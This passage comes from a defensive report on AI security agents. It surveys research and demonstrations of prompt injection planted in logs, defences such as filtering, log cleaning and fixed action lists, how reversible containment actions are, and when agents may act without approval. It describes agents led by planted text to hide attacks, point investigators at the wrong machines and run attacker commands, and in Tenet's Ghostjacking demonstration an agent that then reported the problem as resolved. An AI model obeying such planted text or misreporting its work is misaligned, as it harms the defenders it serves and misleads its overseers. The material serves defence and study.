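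Direct instructions can still work, at least on some models and tasks. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how a consultant at the security company LevelBlue planted such instructions in log entries and asked several unnamed models to summarise them. The models changed the attacker's address in the summary, as instructed, and did not mention the change. These individual demonstrations from 2025 show that the attack was possible, but not how often it worked. Models may also be less likely to detect sabotage in an instruction to change one detail of a summary than in an instruction to install unknown software.

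### Hidden attacks and wasted investigations

*Poisoning the SOC*, presented at DEF CON 34 by Seymour of Salesforce, lists four things an attacker could gain: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, agents that cannot finish their analysis, and tool calls of the attacker's choosing. The first hides an attack, the next two waste the defenders' time, and the last can damage the system directly. Seymour tested which fields written by outsiders survived a real company's log pipeline into its central log system, and whether planted text then influenced the agents. Simpler experiments skip the first check, even though a pipeline may shorten or reformat a field before any model reads it. The published abstract gives no success rates.

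Pandey and Bhujang measured hidden attacks in the most detail. They generated 200 log entries for each of 48 combinations of attack, defence and task, including 120 entries that described an attack. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. When no defence was used, planted text that imitated the layout of the log system's output succeeded in 96% of cases. The model left the attack out or made it sound routine but rarely called it harmless explicitly, so a check for false "harmless" labels would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries.

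The model's advice was harder to corrupt, but the errors were more serious. In up to 39% of cases, the model recommended doing nothing about a real attack. It had no tools to act on its own advice, so the harm would come from a person or another program following it.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested planted log text on a larger scale in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain text meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Across three commercial models without added defences, the planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at worst. These figures also measure effects on a model's analysis of logs, not changes to a live system.

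Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a far lower rate of 16.1%, or 362 successes in 2,250 runs of a log summariser built on five open models. The two projects used different models, logs and planted text, so their figures don't contradict each other, and Fernhollow cannot use either to predict how its own agent will perform.

LevelBlue's third demonstration used a decoy. The consultant deliberately failed to sign in to a Windows machine and planted text in the details that Windows recorded. The model's summary then gave the wrong source for the attempt and pointed to a payroll computer. An analyst who believed the summary would have investigated that computer while the attacker carried on elsewhere. An agent with authority to isolate machines might have disconnected the payroll computer.

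LevelBlue at first withheld this example and later revealed that the vendor was Microsoft. According to LevelBlue, Microsoft's security response team decided that the issue did not meet its published threshold for immediate servicing. Windows accepts far longer text in the fields the consultant used than the documentation he had found suggested, and he had contacted Microsoft in case it had overlooked this. Microsoft's decision is therefore weak evidence of how its security agents handle planted text. The demonstration used an unnamed model with a two-sentence instruction, and the model took no action.

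### Harmful commands

The test setup in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is closer to a defensive agent that makes changes. Shah gave eight models tools for reading cloud logs and running commands, then asked them to investigate problems. Of the 42 test texts, 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless controls. Shah ran each text five times per model under each of three standing instructions. The software intercepted every command that would have changed anything, so the results record what the models tried to do.

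The table gives results for the main instruction, which told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix issues. The last column gives the result when Shah also told the model not to carry out any fixes.

| Model | Tried to run the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Recognised the planted text | Tried the planted command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
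| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The first column counts only exact copies of the planted command, so it understates the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied one, but it tried a different dangerous command in about a fifth of the attack trials. It tried no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried dangerous commands slightly more often in the trials with harmless logs (18%) than in the attack trials.

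Llama 3.3 70B tried dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials. Some of the logs in those trials contained reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, including the commands they had used. Shah wanted to test whether a model would run those commands again. A model that does so can damage a system even without an attacker.

Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and tried to run the rest, which would still have changed a setting on a live system. Whether a model obeyed also depended heavily on how the attack was disguised. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but obeyed another, which imitated a company's written procedures, in all five. Devstral also obeyed the second attack, explaining that "the resolution is documented in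 the logs".

Shah wrote the attacks by hand and used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, so the percentages are approximate. The agents could run any command, so *LogJack* tests how much harm is possible with few restrictions.

The security company Tenet let agents change real settings in demonstrations at DEF CON 34, whereas *LogJack* did not carry out its commands. In the attack that Tenet calls Ghostjacking, a firewall correctly blocked a malicious request and, in doing so, recorded its full text. When someone asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the recorded text and changed the settings that direct visitors to the targeted company's website so that they pointed to an attacker's domain. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the agent then described the problem as resolved.

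SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* says the demonstration used an agent in the programming tool Cursor that had permission to change those settings. Tenet also reported a 90% success rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. The same model never ran a planted command in 160 *LogJack* trials.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Claude Code gives the model different instructions and tools, and the user in Tenet's scenario had asked the agent to fix errors. Tenet also had one AI agent develop the attack through repeated attempts on another, whereas *LogJack* used a fixed set of texts. A fixed benchmark can show that a model is vulnerable, but a good score doesn't show that it will resist someone who keeps adjusting the attack. However, Tenet sells protection for AI agents, and its figure of "9 times out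 of 10" may rest on very few trials. It also tested assistants that a person had asked for help, rather than defensive agents working alone.

In another Tenet demonstration, an agent belonging to Sentry, a service that collects software errors, adopted a false repair from a planted error report. A coding agent received the repair as the Sentry agent's own finding, trusted it and ran the attacker's code. Tenet reported the problems to the companies concerned, which fixed what they could before the talk but acknowledged that they could not fix the underlying weakness from their side.

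None of these figures is for the models a company would choose at the end of 2026. GPT-4.1 accepted Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnoses in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for the older GPT-4o, and *LogJack*'s results from April 2026 vary greatly between models. Current models may well do better, but the Sonnet 4.6 results are a reason to test the complete agent, with its real tools and instructions, before assuming that they do.

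### Filtering and cleaning what the model reads

An input filter checks text for prompt injection before the model sees it. Shah tried three commercial or open filters on *LogJack*'s 32 attacks. Microsoft's and ProtectAI's each caught one, and Google's caught none. A fourth filter, from Amazon, did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log formatting. Shah reported the problem to Microsoft and Google. Google replied that such bypasses were outside its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

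Pasquini and colleagues got similar results. Their false diagnoses passed two filters every time and a third filter 85% of the time. None of the filters raised a false alarm on clean text, so they would not have disrupted an agent's work, but they would have given it little protection.

A more recent system appears to work much better. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen each log entry before the main model read it. The system caught 94.5% of 200 attacks and blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. Without this protection, their baseline model, a fairly small one on a desktop computer, caught 25% of attacks.

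The two tests used different kinds of attack. Koutidis and colleagues took theirs from public collections of requests that AI models ought to refuse, wrapped them in log formatting, and disguised some of them further. They did not include the type of false diagnosis that had fooled Pasquini and colleagues' agents. A request for something dangerous or illegal stands out in a server log in a way that a false but reasonable explanation of a server fault doesn't.

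The filter is also slow, taking a median of about 14 seconds per entry. Fernhollow's agent receives roughly 1,020 alerts a day, so screening a day's alerts would take about four hours of computing and wrongly block one harmless alert. That is practical, but screening the million connections behind those alerts would not be. A faster version, in which a small model selected entries for closer inspection, cut the median to 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the attacks. With either version, a person would still have to review the blocked entries, because the main model never analyses the attacks they record.

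Filters that inspect one log entry at a time can also miss planted text that is spread over several entries. Karanjai and colleagues split text this way so that no single entry looked suspicious, and their attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and checks on the model's output greatly reduced the success rate of LogInject's attacks, to 8.4%, but an attacker can easily send more text to a log. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, eight attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

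Pandey and Bhujang tested three simple defences against attacks that succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without them. Marking log fields as untrusted data reduced the average to 17.3%, adding a filter for suspicious words reduced it to 13.2%, and restricting the model to fixed answers reduced it to 11.8%. Half of the attack types barely worked even without a defence. For the other two, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. Against false claims of authority, requiring fixed answers did worse than only marking the fields as untrusted, with the model labelling 33% of attacks harmless instead of 15%.

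Cleaning removes outsiders' text instead of trying to judge it. Pasquini and colleagues' tool, AIOpsShield, relies on most log entries following a pattern. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends marked text through the application to find which log fields repeat outsiders' text. It then replaces their contents with neutral labels, so a user name might become "User 12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can notice repetition, and people can still read the original log. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with this protection, none succeeded.

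The protection works only for fields that the initial search finds. It may miss log entries without a regular structure, and it does not stop text planted in a threat feed or a compromised tool. Within those limits, it is the most effective defence in these studies because it does not depend on recognising hostile wording.

Cleaning the logs may hinder a security agent more than the published test suggests. Agents solved 17 of 36 fault-finding tasks with cleaned logs and 18 with uncleaned logs, but those tasks involved ordinary faults such as a wrong port number, where a visitor's text rarely matters. In an attack on a website, the text the visitor sent is often the main evidence. An agent that sees only a neutral label in its place can't tell a database attack from a mistyped web address, unless another program has already examined the original and recorded what it found.

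Gazani and colleagues' log software looks for known signs of prompt injection, moves the suspicious text into a separate field and removes the instruction, but keeps the facts about where and when the text arrived. This is fast and predictable, but they acknowledge that fixed patterns miss disguised meanings, so they add a model-based filter like Koutidis and colleagues' after it. The fixed rules also protect that slower filter from attackers who try to overload it with huge amounts of text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* similarly uses ordinary code, when assembling the model's input, for checks it could have left to the model.

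### Limiting what the model can do

Another approach aims to limit the consequences when planted text misleads the model. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design summarised in wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, divides the work between two models. One plans the steps, and the other reads untrusted material but has no tools. A conventional program connects them and checks whether each piece of information may be used for the next step.

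At Fernhollow, the planning model might output a plan to find the source of the failed sign-ins and block it for an hour. The reading model would extract the address from the log. Planted text could make the reading model return the wrong address, but couldn't add a step to the plan, such as changing the website's settings.

Investigations rarely follow a plan made in advance, because what the agent should check next usually depends on what the last log contained. Pasquini and colleagues therefore doubt that defences of this type suit open-ended incident response. If the model that reads the logs may suggest new steps, its suggestions can carry the attacker's diagnosis to the model that acts. This is roughly what happened between Sentry's agent and the coding agent. Separating two agents achieves little if the second acts on a free-form explanation from the first.

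A simpler defense is to make the agent read-only. Shah recommends giving agents the fewest tools they need, because an agent that can only read cannot run a command planted in a log. Planted text can still mislead it into leaving an attack out of a summary or recommending the wrong repair, and a company that wants automatic containment cannot use a read-only agent.

For agents that must make changes, Koutidis and colleagues replace free-form commands with a fixed list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user. The model chooses an action and supplies the details, but doesn't write the command. Ordinary software confirms that the action is on the list and that details such as addresses have the correct format. It then builds the command from a template and checks it for forbidden programs and characters. PocketAgents also limits its agents to listed actions,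 but Koutidis and colleagues add checks on the final command.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the controls with three simulated attack sequences. The model sometimes named its target imprecisely and sometimes switched from the right action to a different one. The controls stopped both kinds of error before any command left the central system. The test was small, the researchers describe it as preliminary, and several of them work for a company that sells security services. They recommend human review or a delay before commands run.

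Such a list would have stopped the change to the website's settings in Tenet's demonstration, unless it permitted changes of that kind. Like the format check in PocketAgents, it would not stop a correctly written request for a permitted action on the wrong target, such as Fernhollow's own name server. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still try to influence the choice of action and target.

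The organisation can use ordinary code to limit which addresses the agent can block. The connector can enforce the never-block list and, as a rule-based tool should, accept addresses only from fields that the server or firewall filled in, never from the model's own explanation. Both checks suit an action with one simple target, but they are much harder to apply to access policies, where the agent may combine accounts, machines and conditions in many ways.

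These limits also don't address hidden attacks, because an agent that wrongly dismisses an alert makes no change to the protected system. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support its judgment that an alert is harmless, and forbidding it to recommend inaction unless software can check that evidence. For serious alerts, they would treat the model's answer only as advice.

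Customers have no reason to address instructions to a security agent when they type a user name, so such text is a strong sign of an attack, even if the request that carried it failed. Gazani and colleagues' system reports each detected attempt on the security team's dashboard instead of silently deleting it. With these reports, the administrators at Fernhollow would know that somebody was trying to influence the agent and could check what it had done since the first attempt.

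## Which defensive changes can be undone

If that check reveals a harmful change, the administrators will want to undo it. Vendors often treat reversibility as a property of the command: the firewall has a command for removing a block, so blocking is reversible. But removing the block doesn't bring back the orders the shop lost while it was in place. A stricter definition calls a change reversible only if it meets four conditions:

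1. A record of the earlier state exists.
2. The route for restoring that state still works after the change.
3. Restoration happens soon enough to prevent serious harm.
4. The organisation can make good whatever harm occurs in the meantime.

A lockout fails the second condition because the change cuts off the management path. The third condition is easy to misjudge because "soon enough" includes the time it takes someone to notice a problem, which is often far longer than the repair takes.

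### Six actions at Fernhollow

| Action | Can Fernhollow restore the earlier state? | Can it make good the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | Yes, the firewall removes the rule itself | Usually, since most customers can order later |
| Isolate a machine | Yes, if the route to it survives | Depends on the machine |
| Disable an account | Yes, the account keeps its settings | Usually, unless a deadline passes |
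| Destroy a credential | No, but a new one may do the same job | Yes for a password, no for the only key to encrypted files |
| Wipe a machine that held evidence | Only what a backup contains | Not the loss of the evidence |
| Delete logs | Only if another copy exists | Rarely |

The timed block is the closest to fully reversible, but even that depends on which address is blocked. Blocking one customer for an hour costs Fernhollow little, but an hour-long block on the bank that processes its card payments, on the busiest day of the year, costs it sales it may never recover.

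Isolation varies even more in how easily it can be undone. If the agent isolates a clerk's laptop, the clerk can borrow another, but isolating the identity provider may lock out the administrators who would have to undo it. The command is the same in both cases, so a list that labels "isolate machine" as reversible is wrong for some machines.

A disabled account keeps its password, mailbox and permissions, and an administrator can re-enable it. Deleting the account would destroy some of these. Even disabling an account can do lasting harm if it runs a scheduled job, such as sending the payroll file to the bank on the last working day of the month.

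For credentials, restoring the earlier state may be the wrong aim. If an attacker has stolen a password, restoring it would be unsafe, and a new one works just as well for its user. The hard part is finding every program that used the old password. But if the agent destroys the only copy of an encryption key, a new key won't open the old files.

Wiping a machine removes the attacker's program, but also the traces that would show how the attacker got in and what they took. A backup can restore the user's files but not those traces. Copying the disk and memory first preserves them. Gao and colleagues divide recovery into six stages and put preserving evidence before evicting the attacker. Isolating the machine while someone makes the copy is usually better than wiping it immediately.

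An agent might delete logs for an innocent reason, such as freeing space on a disk that an attack has filled. Deleting them can also prevent people from undoing the agent's other changes, if the logs held the only record of what it had altered.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025, hundreds of calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed on the network of Optus, the country's second-largest telecommunications provider. People made the change that caused the failures, but it closely resembled a containment action because an engineer isolated a piece of equipment as a precaution. Kerry Schott conducted an independent review for Optus's board. The fullest account of her findings is in the trade publication CommsDay, whose coverage was reproduced by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

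Nokia, a contractor, was upgrading Optus's firewalls. Six earlier upgrades of the same type of firewall in this programme had been done without isolation, but this time an Optus engineer chose isolation "to err on the side of caution". A firewall's traffic must be diverted before the firewall is isolated. The instructions to Nokia did not make this step clear, and Nokia picked an old procedure that left it out. Nobody caught the omission in three peer reviews.

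Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected by other paths. Emergency calls did not reliably reconnect, because each one needed a fresh registration and the phone had to find another place to connect. Of 605 emergency call attempts, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 got through on a rival's network, and 455 failed.

The first alert came within minutes, and Nokia attributed it to the planned work. A second followed about half an hour later. Optus asked whether it was connected with the firewall, but nobody investigated. Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, and the operators passed on none of these reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m. it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service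 returned within minutes.

The change would have passed most tests of reversibility, because everyone knew the earlier state, the route to the gateway still worked, and unlocking it was quick. But it took more than 13 hours for anyone to realise that the gateway needed unlocking, and unlocking it could not undo the failed emergency calls. Information Age reported that the outage had been linked to multiple deaths. In July 2026 the communications regulator took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging that the company breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). That count is well above the 455 failed calls in the review, though the two may not measure the same thing.

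Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of discipline in following procedure. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, disputes this. It argues that the engineer doing the work followed the chosen, peer-reviewed procedure correctly, and that the review never explains why people chose it. If the procedure was at fault, a program that followed it perfectly would have locked the gateway in the same way.

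The schedule made the failure worse because Nokia locked the gateway the night before it was due to upgrade the firewall. Nobody was working on the firewall in between, so a lock that expired automatically after an hour would probably have limited the failure to that hour.

### Changes that reverse themselves

Many network devices already support a change that lapses unless someone confirms it. The feature belongs to NETCONF, a protocol that administrators' software uses to configure network equipment, and the standard that defines it is RFC 6241. It works like this:

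1. The software sends the change and marks it as needing confirmation.
2. The device applies the change and starts a timer, set to ten minutes by default.
3. If the software sends a second, ordinary commit before the time runs out, the change becomes permanent.
4. If it doesn't, the device returns to its previous configuration.

The standard, as quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, requires the last step, the rollback. The device does this on its own, so nobody has to connect to it. If a change cuts the administrator off, the rollback restores access once the deadline passes. Juniper, a router maker, gives this as a reason to use the feature in its manual page *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*.

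The device also reverts if the connection that carried the change closes before confirmation, unless the software has marked the change as persistent. Only the timer or an explicit cancellation can reverse a persistent change, according to Kent (2019) in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a message to the working group's mailing list. A non-persistent change is safer when the change might cut its own connection, but the device would also remove a good block during an attack if the connection dropped for an unrelated reason.

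The confirmation is the weak point, because if the agent that made the change also confirms it, the confirmation shows only that the agent can still connect to the device. Fernhollow could use a separate program that looks up a name, signs in as a test user and places a test order, and confirms the change only if all three work. The test has to cover whatever the change might break. At Optus, the checks after the work showed call failures rising, but the engineers missed this, so they would probably have confirmed the lock. Optus's monitoring also combined emergency calls for the whole country, which hid a failure in a few states.

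An expiring rule has an end time and no confirmation step. The connector sets the end time when it gives the firewall the rule, and the firewall deletes the rule at that time, even if it has worked well. Expiring rules are the better default for blocking an outside address, because a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it.

Defensive changes that expire automatically can let an attacker back in. This is a familiar trade-off in deciding how long to block an address, but the risk is more serious for an isolated machine. If a clerk's laptop returns to the network after an hour with the attacker's program still running, isolation has only delayed the attack. An organisation therefore has to decide, for each action and machine, which state is safer if nobody responds. An infected laptop should stay isolated until someone examines it, but a payment server that the agent isolated on weak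 evidence should probably be reconnected.

The agent could also renew a block when it sees fresh evidence, but an attacker who forges traffic can supply it indefinitely. Requiring a person to decide after a set number of renewals would stop a temporary block from becoming permanent this way.

### Saved configurations and overlapping changes

An administrator can undo a change by loading a saved configuration, which is a copy of the device's settings from before the change. Unlike a timer, this still works weeks later, when someone discovers that a rule has been blocking a supplier.

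Restoring a saved copy of a system's settings undoes every change made since the copy was saved, not only the agent's. Suppose the agent tightens an access policy on Monday, and on Tuesday an administrator removes the access of an employee who has left. If the administrators restore the copy saved before the agent's change, the former employee can get in again. Restoring data is riskier still, because returning the payment server to last night's backup erases today's orders. The Australian Signals Directorate lists system restoration and data rollback among the destructive or irreversible changes that need human approval.

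The alternative is to reverse only the unwanted change, but later changes may depend on it. *Confirmed commit* (2013), a message to the Internet Engineering Task Force's NETCONF list, describes a small case. One change that needs confirmation sets a previously nonexistent setting to 20, and a second sets it to 30 before anyone has confirmed the first. When the time allowed for confirmation runs out, the writer could not tell from the standard whether the device should return the setting to 20 or remove it.

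Administrators who make two changes a week will seldom have to undo changes that affect each other. An agent that makes 40 changes in a night creates 780 pairs of changes that could affect each other (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Undoing the changes in reverse order restores the original state, but only if nobody else has changed anything in the meantime.

For example, Optus shortened a timer that controlled how long a phone on its network kept trying to connect an emergency call before trying something else. It cut the timer from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel 6A phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Other Australian carriers set theirs to between 150 and 600 seconds. The change was sensible and easy to reverse, but when the gateway went down, the short timer appears to have made phones less likely to move to another carrier's network.

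Even among phones that did move to another network, many took 40 to 60 seconds, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, and the caller might hear only silence during that time. The timer was probably not the only cause, because some phones also spent time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed. Optus has since restored the 600-second setting. But an engineer judging whether the gateway lock could be undone would have had no obvious reason to consider a timer shortened for one model of phone.

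### Staged rollout and the Cloudflare outage

A staged rollout means applying a change to a small part of the network, checking the result, and then extending the change step by step. This limits how many people a mistake affects before someone reverses it.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that shows the purpose of staging. A critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, had just become public. Cloudflare's web application firewall checks the contents of requests for signs of attack. To protect more React users, the company began raising the amount of data the firewall could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

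During that rollout, engineers switched off an internal set of test rules. According to Converge Digest, they used a configuration system that sends changes to the entire fleet within seconds, and Cyber Daily also notes that this change had no gradual rollout. This second change triggered a bug in an older version of the proxy, the program that relays requests to websites, which caused the proxy to return errors. Failures began at 08:47 UTC and ended at 09:12, after Cloudflare reverted the change. Cloudflare (2025) says the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves.

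Within 25 minutes, Cloudflare's engineers had noticed the problem, found the cause and restored the old setting. The damage was still large because the change reached every machine at once. If Cloudflare had first sent it to a representative 1% of its machines, the errors would have affected about 0.28% of its traffic, and engineers could have stopped the rollout before it reached the rest.

Making a trial representative is difficult. The outage affected only customers whose traffic went through the older proxy with a particular set of rules switched on, so a trial on machines running the newer proxy would not have revealed the problem. Earlier successes can also be unrepresentative. Fifteen of Optus's eighteen firewalls had already been upgraded without trouble, but the sixteenth upgrade followed a different procedure, which the first fifteen had not tested.

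Staging also delays protection. While a new defence covers 1% of the machines, attackers can still use the flaw against the other 99%. This delay matters for the larger inspection limit, which guarded against a critical flaw. It is a weaker reason for skipping staging on the second change, because switching off test rules protects nobody directly. That change may still have seemed urgent because it was part of an urgent task, and the engineers may have needed to make it to continue the rollout.

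Cloudflare had already suffered a longer outage on 18 November, which lasted about two hours and ten minutes and also followed a change meant to reduce a security problem. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over its other work. Cloudflare later described one result, a system named Snapstone that rolls out configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health as they spread, and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could do this before, but it took each of them a lot of work and they did it inconsistently.

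These safeguards can fail too. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches, which let engineers turn off part of a running system, but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. An automatic rollback triggered by a faulty reading of the network's health could remove a working defence during an attack.

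Fernhollow can apply an access policy to five members of staff before the other 195, but it can't roll out a firewall change in stages because it has only one firewall. Emergency containment is harder to stage in an organization of any size, since blocking an attacker at one of ten entrances leaves nine open.

### Rehearsing on a copy of the network

A company with only one of each machine can still try a change on a copy. Gao and colleagues tested a planner on a digital twin, where it tries out each proposed recovery action.

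The planner first saves the twin's state as a checkpoint. A language model proposes two actions, and the system works through two possible continuations of each. For every step, another model writes commands to perform the step and to check it. The software confirms that the files, services and network paths in those commands exist, then runs the commands on the twin. If any step in any continuation fails, the system discards the action. It returns the twin to the checkpoint before each trial, so that every proposal starts from the same state.

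Those checkpoints meet the four conditions almost perfectly because nobody uses the twin, so restoring one loses no customers and erases no orders. Restoring the live network could do both, which is why rehearsal is most useful before a change and much less useful as a guide to undoing one.

The rehearsal checks whether a command achieves its purpose on the machine under repair, but it is less suited to finding damage elsewhere. The planner's mathematics has a similar gap because it assumes, to keep the calculation manageable, that each machine recovers independently. That would be a poor assumption at Fernhollow, where almost every repair depends on the name server.

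A copy can also leave out the dependency that matters. Gao and colleagues ran even the final commands on the twin, so their tests could not reveal anything it lacked. Even an exact copy of Optus's own equipment would have been incomplete, because whether an emergency call got through depended partly on the software in the caller's phone. Laboratory tests after the outage found that Apple and Samsung phones behaved differently. To predict the failure, the copy would have needed a selection of phones and rival networks for them to connect to, and someone would have had to think of testing an emergency call.

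### SENTINEL-RL's rule for acting alone

SENTINEL-RL, the containment design by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, lets the agent act alone only on actions it classes as reversible, such as isolating an email or cutting off a live session. A person must approve actions classed as irreversible, such as wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent also has to write a reversal script for every action it proposes.

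The classes don't quite match the four conditions. Nobody can restore a session after the agent cuts it off. The user has to sign in again and may lose unsaved work, which is usually tolerable. Conversely, the paper counts disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although reconnecting it may take one command. The paper seems to sort actions partly by how much harm they could do, which is reasonable, but a buyer who reads "reversible" literally would expect a different list.

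The paper is also inconsistent about what the agent may do alone. One passage allows reversible containment to run automatically once a second language model, the critic, has checked the reasoning. Others require a person to approve any change to the infrastructure or its configuration. If every such change needs approval, the distinction between the two classes matters much less.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues built and tested a system that loads sign-in records, raises alerts, investigates them and recommends a response. Its trained component chooses among five actions: querying the security software on machines, querying the user directory, checking threat intelligence, examining the firewall, and ending the investigation with a verdict. None of these changes the protected system. The median time from first warning to written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. According to the abstract, this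 includes human approval, but the timing breakdown ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen.

The researchers report no test of the reversal scripts or the kill switch, which is supposed to return the system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute. They could test the scripts fairly simply by running an action on the twin, running its reversal script, and comparing the result with a saved checkpoint, then repeating this with other changes made in between. Without such results, it's unknown how often a script would restore the earlier state, especially if the agent that wrote it had misunderstood that state. The system's log records a hash of the network's state at each decision. A hash is a short fingerprint that can show whether two states differ, but it can't be used to rebuild the earlier state.

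On eight days of records that were not used to train the detection system, 91% of its positive verdicts were correct. At that rate, if each positive verdict led to a containment action, the scripts would have to reverse about nine in every hundred actions.

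## When an agent may act without approval

A person who checks each proposed action could stop some of those mistakes before they do harm, but the attacker keeps working during the check. Whether the agent should wait for approval depends on the action. Even a strong advocate of autonomous defence wants approval for some actions, and cautious official guidance allows others without it.

### The argument from speed

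Supporters of letting agents act alone argue that attacks now move faster than people can respond, so waiting for a person does more harm than an occasional mistake by the agent. This argument depends on the agent being competent enough to make few mistakes.

There is good evidence that intruders move quickly. Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes and a minimum of 27 seconds. If Fernhollow's on-call administrator needs 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and read the evidence, she has nine minutes left to stop the average intruder, but the fastest would have reached another system before she had signed in.

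eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes an incident from a later CrowdStrike report in which intruders took over an account and stole data in less than five minutes. That report covers the year to June 2026. It also counts automated attacks, which earlier editions left out, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so a comparison with previous years would be misleading.

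Attackers now use agents of their own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a program that uses language models to automate most stages of a break-in. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The program's noisy network activity may well set off alerts, but the FBI warns that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google researchers found a campaign in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass credential theft in under six hours. These two times cover different parts of an attack and describe fast cases rather than typical ones.

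The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the most recent official warning, an alert titled *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, on 30 November 2026. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used these frameworks against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA says attackers who use them target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes.

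The argument for letting an agent act without approval is strongest for small, temporary actions. Suppose a noisy automated attack reaches a clerk's laptop at 3 a.m. and Fernhollow's agent receives an alert within a minute. Isolating the laptop by mistake would inconvenience the clerk in the morning, but leaving it connected for 20 minutes could let the intruder reach the identity provider. The attacker's software can also work on several machines at once, and Fernhollow's two administrators are both asleep.

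In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that AI should detect and repair at machine speed without waiting for human approval at every step, and he accepts that the outcomes won't always be perfect. He is the chief executive of Sevii, which has a commercial interest in the products he recommends. Yet he would still have staff approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems, so under his rules Fernhollow's agent would have to ask before isolating the payment server.

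Aubley also says that defenders give attackers a 241-day head start on average. A delay that long can't come mainly from waiting for approval. An agent might shorten the delay by investigating more alerts, but it could do that with read-only access.

Support for speed also comes from outside the industry. Futurescot reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre envisions "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed. The agency also helped write guidance that restricts agents to low-risk tasks. The two positions are compatible because the guidance applies to current use, while the vision is about the future.

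The speed figures show only that people are often too slow. They don't show that a fast agent does more good than harm, and in the cyber range every automated defender did worse than doing nothing against one of the two attackers. Defenders can also deal with fast attacks through measures that are in place before the attack starts, so nobody has to react in five minutes. CISA points out that the new tools use the same techniques and exploit the same vulnerabilities as before, so it recommends patching, removing systems from the internet where possible, using sign-in methods that resist phishing, and dividing networks so that one compromised machine exposes less.

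In its alert, CISA advises organisations to designate authorised users who can carry out preapproved and tested containment actions, but does not call for autonomous containment. Preapproval lets people act faster because the difficult questions are already settled. If Fernhollow's administrator has a tested command for isolating a laptop and already knows when she may use it, she might need only 10 minutes instead of 20, which is still too slow to stop the five-minute theft.

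### The argument for approval

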